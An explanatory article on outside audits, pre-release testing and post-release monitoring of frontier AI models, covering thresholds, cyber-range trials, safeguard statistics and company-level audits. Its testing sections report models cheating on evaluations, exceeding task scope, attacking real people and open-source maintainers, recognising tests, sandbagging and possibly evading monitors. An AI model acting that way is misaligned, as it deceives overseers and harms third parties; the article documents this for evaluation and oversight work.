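# Third-party audits of frontier AI models before release, and monitoring after it

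## What audits and post-release monitoring of frontier models are

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, an outside body systematically checks the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that is not public. Any of this work done before the developer makes the model available to customers or the public is a pre-release audit. Post-market monitoring is the collection and analysis of information after release to detect new or changed risks. Monitoring has to follow the audit because, after release, the developer retrains the model, connects it to new tools and adjusts its filters, and customers use it in ways that nobody tested.

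*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in this full sense, as the paper defines it, did not yet exist. It found a patchwork of voluntary outside testing, in which most testers had no more access than an ordinary user.

### Which models count as frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, so self-driving car software is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The developer is the company that trains a frontier model or substantially extends what it can do, not a company that only builds a product on someone else's model.

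Applying the phrase "at or near" requires a numerical threshold. Brundage and colleagues consider a model to be at the frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Legal definitions tend to be based on what went into the model instead. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

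The two methods can classify the same model differently. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Each of these record-setting models is a frontier model under the capability definition but not under the California statute, so the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model does not apply to it. The statute's broad way of counting operations does not change this, because the company's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

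Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold can also be too broad. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It seems unlikely that 200 models would all be within a year of the best. Under the revenue threshold, California would require a start-up with modest sales and an outstanding model to produce a short report at release, but not to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

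Lawmakers have reason to prefer the cruder measure, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will buy before training starts but cannot know how the finished model will rank against its rivals. Brundage and colleagues concede that such proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for the companies they bind. They ask only that whoever writes a threshold into a rule also be able to change it. SB 53 partly meets this request by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

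### What evaluation, verification, assessment and audit each do with a claim

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon.

An evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers might ask it about the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail, and score the answers. The score is only as good as the elicitation, meaning the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do. A model that scores badly after an hour of casual prompting might score well after a week of expert work.

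Verification means checking whether a particular statement is true. The sentence about amateurs is too loose to verify because it doesn't specify what counts as help, or compared with what. A verifier could check a narrower version, such as "the model scored below the threshold on this test with its filters switched off", by rerunning the test or reading the logs. They could also assess whether the test supports the conclusion. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading developers, describes a similar case, in which an outside reviewer checks whether the laboratory questions represent the obstacle that experts identified or merely measure general knowledge of microbiology. Verification is rare in practice, and Brundage and colleagues attribute this partly to developers, who have seldom made claims specific enough to verify.

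"Assessment" is the umbrella word, and covers evaluation, verification or any mixture of them.

An audit examines the claim as part of the company's conduct. The auditor checks who ran the tests and on which version of the model, whether anyone left out an unwelcome result, and whether the release decision followed the company's own rules. This requires internal records and conversations with staff as well as access to the model. The auditor then reports findings, which are specific conclusions about a model, a safeguard or a practice, and should state an assurance level, which is how much confidence the findings deserve given what the auditor saw.

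Developers can no longer always claim that a model cannot meaningfully help a novice cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, restricting who may use it, or monitoring suspicious accounts. Developers must then claim that the model might help a novice but the safeguards will prevent it, which is harder to audit. Many safeguards sit outside the model, and a developer can change them without changing the model, so a check made before release provides little evidence about the safeguards six months later.

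### Safety frameworks and system cards

Auditors get much of their material from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

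The Frontier Model Forum describes two steps that most frameworks follow. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. An outsider can help at either step, by checking the capability tests or attacking the safeguards.

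A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It describes how the developer kept the framework's promises for that model, so an auditor can compare the two documents with each other and with the developer's internal evidence. But Brundage and colleagues observe that frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely. System cards vary widely in what they report about outside testers, and some do not name them.

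### Where outsiders can enter a model's life

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report from an international scientific exchange, divides risk management into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. Dividing a model's life into more stages helps when considering outside access.

Outsiders usually have no part in training. They could check some things, such as how much computing the developer used, but only with access to its internal records. After training, a developer's own staff can use a new model before any customer sees it, and some models may never leave the company. SB 53 does not count internal use as deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. It does require large developers to send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risk they see in internal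 use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A summary reveals much less than an inspection would, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors typically cannot see the systems that run inside a company.

A developer usually gives chosen testers access to a model in the weeks before release and may still change the model or its safeguards in response to what they find. Under the California statute, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

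Once a model is released, anyone with an account can test it, including academics, customers and hobbyists. Having so many testers is itself a strength, but they see only the model's answers, not the training data, internal test results or account monitoring. Their work is even more important because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

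Developers update models after release, often many times. They may train a model further, make it cheaper to run, or change how several copies of it work together in one product. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently make such changes without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk. The remedy is to agree in advance on a cadence (how often an assessment is repeated) and on triggers (events, such as a new release or a serious incident, that start a reassessment regardless of the schedule).

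Retirement is the stage that gets the least attention. Once a developer switches off a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat an old test on it unless the company keeps a copy available for testing. A stored copy can still be stolen, so California's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as using it. A developer cannot retire a model in this way if its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are free to download, because the developer cannot recall them.

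These boundaries are less clear in practice. The Singapore report focuses on agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own over many steps. It warns that agents blur the stages because testing before deployment is a poor guide to how an agent behaves once it is running.

### Why outside scrutiny, and why it is hard

The first reason to have outsiders test a model is that its developers have blind spots. A team that has spent months on a model shares assumptions about it, and may lack a specialist in one of the many fields where the model could do damage. There is some direct evidence that outsiders catch problems. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It is unclear how many of those problems the developers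 would have found themselves with more time, but they tend to be short of time before a release.

The other reason is commercial incentive. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. This argument relies more on evidence from other industries than from AI. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where too much self-certification allowed commercial pressure to override safety concerns. Several of them work for organisations that do outside assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the conflict they describe would exist regardless of who pointed it out.

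The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, is more cautious. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and holds that it can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Brundage and colleagues say the same of audits. The disagreement is over who decides when an outside check is appropriate. If the developer decides, the check is weakest when the developer has a strong incentive to skip it.

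Frontier models are hard to scrutinize because the evidence is confidential and changes fast. Some of the secrecy is justified. A full description of a filter helps people get around it, and a detailed account of how someone might misuse a model for weapons work is itself dangerous. Public information is therefore too limited to settle the important questions, and developers largely set the terms on which auditors see private information. According to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

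### From invited testers to calls for audits

In 2023 outside testing before release was mostly red-teaming by invitation, in which a developer asked chosen experts to attack a model and report what they found, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. That year the evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, and the first one appeared in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested models before release. By 2025 some outsiders were reviewing a developer's reasoning as well as its model. METR, for instance, examined Anthropic's methods and evidence in a report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, and in January 2026 they called for full audits of whole companies. Later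 that year Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies to confirm that any agreed slowdown in AI development was real. Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. When Amodei made his proposal, there was still no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Critics immediately questioned whether evaluators based inside a company could remain independent.

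## Testing a model before release

An outside organization that tests a model before release must first choose a threat model (a description of who or what might cause harm, and how). It must then obtain the right version of the model, get it to perform as well as it can, score the results, compare them with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, and report its findings. A mistake at almost any of these steps can make the model look safer than it is.

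The procedure also depends on what the tester is examining. A capability test measures whether the model could do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model despite the developer's protections. A tendency test examines what the model does without being asked, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its authority. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the others. A model can be good at hacking, refuse every stranger who asks it to hack, and still break into a system on its own initiative when it gets stuck on a task.

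### Choosing a threat model

The choice of threat model determines what a test leaves out. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two dangers: that AI could automate AI research, and that a model could copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. Its narrower September 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 considered whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. METR had ten working days of access and five tasks, so it could hardly have done more. Someone who hears only that METR tested the model before release may assume that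 the test covered much more.

Testers use indirect measures of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because they cannot let the harm happen. The easiest to run is a written exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the organisation SecureBio. An uplift trial is more direct, because it compares how well people perform a relevant task with and without the model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes uplift trials on virology protocols and on a catastrophic biology scenario, alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of specialists worked through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. An expert's opinion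 of what would help a novice is weaker evidence than watching novices try, though it is much quicker to collect.

### Obtaining the right version

If a model refuses to write code that exploits a security flaw, the tester cannot tell whether the model is able to write it. Capability testers therefore ask for a version without safeguards. The developer may switch off the filters around the model, or supply a "helpful-only" model trained to answer any request, however harmful. For GPT-5, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biosafety testers use versions both with and without safeguards.

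Testing a model without its safeguards is useful even though no customer will ever have that version, because users find ways around safeguards, a thief who copies the weights can remove them, and the developer may relax them later. The result is an estimate of what the model could do if its safeguards failed, not how it will behave in ordinary use. A test of the safeguards themselves needs the exact product that customers will get, with every filter running.

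Testers also have to know which checkpoint they have. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Testers often receive an early one because the final one does not exist yet. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but the observations in it dated from September 23 and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

A few weeks of further training can change the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be luck, since two equally able checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one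 nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. Early testing can therefore show that a model is already dangerous, but cannot establish that the released version will be safe.

A model tested shortly before release is probably very similar to what customers get, but the developer has little time to change anything in response to the results. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out four days later, on November 17.

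### Eliciting and scoring

How well a model does on a test depends on how long the tester lets it work and what tools it has. AISI plots progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step test, against the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and writes, with a limit of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If a tester stops a model early, the result may reflect the token limit more than the model's ability.

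Outside auditors are at a disadvantage because each model is new to them, while its developer has worked with it for months. Developers can reduce this gap by sharing what they know. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the software through which the model uses tools and works over many steps. METR also received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

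Even so, METR could not produce a score that it trusted. Its usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

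| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

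Models have also become too capable for the available tasks to measure fully. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find the upper limit of its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. By September, METR was relying mainly on the developer's own evidence, so its conclusions depended more on what the developer chose to share. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and ran only a few tests itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

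### The AI Security Institute's cyber-range runs

Cybersecurity is easier to test directly, because testers can build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI did not deliberately leave a way into this one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path without human help.

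The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

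GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

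The test conditions limit how far these results generalise. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks.

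The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside. The runs therefore do not show that either model could have completed the attack from the intended starting point. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and still failed. However, AISI noted that better software around the models, larger budgets or a human guiding them could have improved the results.

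AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, on a weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the new range to last much longer. AISI can still use the range to rank models by time and cost, but a model much better than GPT-6.2 Astra would also succeed every time.

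### Comparing the result with the threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests this second ability almost directly, and AISI said that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

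*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older model had missed, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, Elite. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

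Failure on the Elite challenges is less reassuring than it looks, because Irregular grouped them by predicted difficulty, and the predictions do not match the results very well. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but 30% of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard ones.

AISI and Irregular used different targets, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat a hardened one. Zero Energy was better defended than AISI's earlier ranges but worse defended than a well-run network with a security team. The threshold does not specify how hardened a target has to be, so the classification is a matter of judgement. Before the model's release, OpenAI cautiously announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This seems right, because a success proves that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may only mean that the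 tester did not try hard enough.

### Reporting

An audit report should say which version of the model the testers had, for how long, under what conditions, and who could change the report's text. METR's reports include much of this information. Its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For the Claude models, METR wrote a draft that Anthropic could review and edit, then METR approved the final text in the system card.

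Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased versions and snapshots, as confidential. This especially affects tests without safeguards, which may use an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model that is never released. The most informative capability results can therefore remain under the developer's control long after the product is on sale.

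### Testing safeguards, and what a clean record proves

Outsiders test safeguards with the techniques a malicious user might try, such as disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or persuading the model it is playing a game. Models whose weights are free to download need a different approach, because anyone can retrain them to remove their refusals. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them this way itself to estimate the worst case, and asked outside assessors to review the method. The assessors recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

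Suppose that testers attack a safeguard n times and it holds every time. If the true probability of failure on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of a perfect record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

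After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures if users made a million similar attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials, which is feasible for an automated test but not for a human expert. The same reasoning applies when a model succeeds in every trial, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its 12 runs in Zero Energy. The approximation is rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the model's failure rate, so its true success rate under those conditions could be as low as 78%.

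The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations that will occur after release. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials, because a filter that catches one will probably catch the rest. Attackers also search for weaknesses rather than picking requests at random, and once someone publishes a weakness, others can reuse it. The 3/n bound is therefore more useful for accidents than for deliberate attacks. For attacks, a more informative measure is how many hours a skilled team needed to get past the safeguards, or how many it spent without succeeding.

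### Tendencies

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives an example of what a tendency test looks for. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It focuses on whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. In Apollo's view, a developer must be able to show that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that it never occurred in internal use, and that the developer would notice if a model reasoned about doing it. A pre-release test of the finished model mainly addresses the second of these points.

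Some tendency tests put the model in a situation that tempts it to misbehave. OpenAI built one after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents given an impossible task looked for a way out. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. The strength of the 0.0% result depends on the number of trials, since the upper bound on the true rate would be 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

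Independent results were less favourable. GPT-6 Astra sometimes exceeded its scope in outside tests, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These results can all be correct, because a model's tendencies depend heavily on the situation. A model may behave perfectly in the kinds of trap its developer anticipated but badly in others.

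Some of the most important evidence about models' tendencies has come from tests of their capabilities. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluations only after it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed their design. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after similar incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

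### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may deliberately do worse on a capability test (sandbagging). A good result shows only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the situations in a tendency test and always behaves well in those. Of 300 trials without a failure, only 30 provide information about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those situations rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every situation, no number of trials can provide this information. Testers usually do not know how many of the situations a model recognises.

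METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits the conclusions it can draw from its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

One partial remedy is for evaluators to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or is holding back. OpenAI has given some testers access to this reasoning, as Anthropic did for METR with Mythos 5.1. This works only if the model writes down what it is really thinking. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's policy of not training its models against their written reasoning, because that might teach them to hide their intentions. Another partial remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by using real tasks, as OpenAI did in its simulation with internal coding tasks.

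Google DeepMind proposes testing whether a model can scheme, rather than whether it is inclined to. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* sets out tests of two abilities it considers prerequisites for scheming: working out facts about one's own situation and getting around oversight. A model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully after release, even if it is inclined to. The paper makes this case for the Gemini models that were current at the time. The argument assumes that the model is not failing deliberately, and it no longer applies once models acquire these abilities.

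Better behaviour can also be a cause for concern. In June 2026 METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra show such a drop in misbehaviour. The drop may reflect better training, and the scope violations that outsiders found suggest that the model does not hide everything. But METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle such questions, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

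Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In November Apollo announced a trial of a different approach, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had already made evaluations its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, because testing today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

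### The forms of outside testing

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a question such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. In a methodology review, assessors examine how OpenAI tested the model and interpreted the results, as they did for gpt-oss. A review made sense in that case because few organisations outside the major companies have the equipment to repeat experiments that large. In expert probing, specialists use the model on realistic tasks from their own field and give structured opinions, as the biology panel did. OpenAI treats red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, as a separate activity.

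The Frontier Model Forum classifies third-party testing by its purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment, robustness work examines the same safety claims with different methods, and supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. OpenAI's independent evaluations mostly count as robustness work, and so does red-teaming, which the Forum calls adversarial testing. Expert probing is closest to supplementation.

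Besides methodology reviews like OpenAI's, confirmation includes holistic review, which examines the developer's whole argument that a model is safe, and replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests. Replication is most useful for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. It can reveal programming errors, biased scoring, or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the question. A methodology review would miss an error that appears only when the test runs, but it can reveal that a well-run test measures the wrong thing. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but that a model near or above one may also need testing by other methods. This distinction is difficult to apply because the developer's own tests usually determine how far away the threshold appears to be.

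Both lists date from 2025 and mostly describe separate, time-limited projects. Leading companies have since committed to hosting outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that these evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. They could then check claims about how the company trains and uses a model internally, which no test of the finished model can settle. For example, they could check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

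## Examining the company behind the model

Examining a model doesn't show whether its developer monitors every internal use of it. A developer can also cause harm with a model that it never releases, or by letting someone steal one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to make the whole company their main focus. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. Auditors are prone to these errors because they tend to examine what is easiest to see rather than what is most dangerous.

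### How a correct result can mislead

Besides its main product, a large developer has many other models in use, including newer and older checkpoints, research models, previews for business partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. An auditor who examines only the main product may find it well controlled and miss a worse problem in one of the others. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

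In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anyone testing the public product during those months could have accurately reported that its filters worked.

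Anthropic then had a model search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar gaps it did not know about. Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

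An audit result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can only write text, and a month later the developer lets it browse the web and run code. The report is still accurate about the chatbot the auditor tested, but customers now use a different product. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Much smaller changes can also cause it, such as a new filter threshold or a new rule about which of several models answers a given user. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, as The Next Web notes, so an earlier test of those safeguards would no longer describe the product. An audit can have the same problem from the first day if the auditor tests a trial setup that differs from the one customers get.

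Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer ten harmless-looking questions, in separate conversations, that add up to a plan. Monitoring can fail in a similar way. An AI agent might behave well in tests, and a second copy of the same model might reliably catch misbehaving agents, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that text that turns an agent against its instructions might also work on the monitor. Testing the agent and the monitor separately would not reveal this. Anthropic made a related correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication, clarifying that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Testing parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls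 can keep it low even when the model on its own looks alarming.

The last of the four errors is to judge a company's security by that of its product. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its model weights or training systems exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and suspect many more cases. Anthropic had a less serious breach in 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential that lets software use the models). For about two weeks, they could use it to reach Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Nobody took weights or customer data, but Anthropic learned of the breach only from an outsider's tip.

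### What an auditor examines inside a company

Brundage and colleagues divide the work into models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Unreleased models are especially hard to audit because an outsider may not know that they exist. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests. An auditor would want to know who can use such a model, which systems it can reach, and how it is monitored. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the same document also disclosed that unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to prevent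 employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An auditor could find out what "most" means by comparing the monitoring logs with the records of use.

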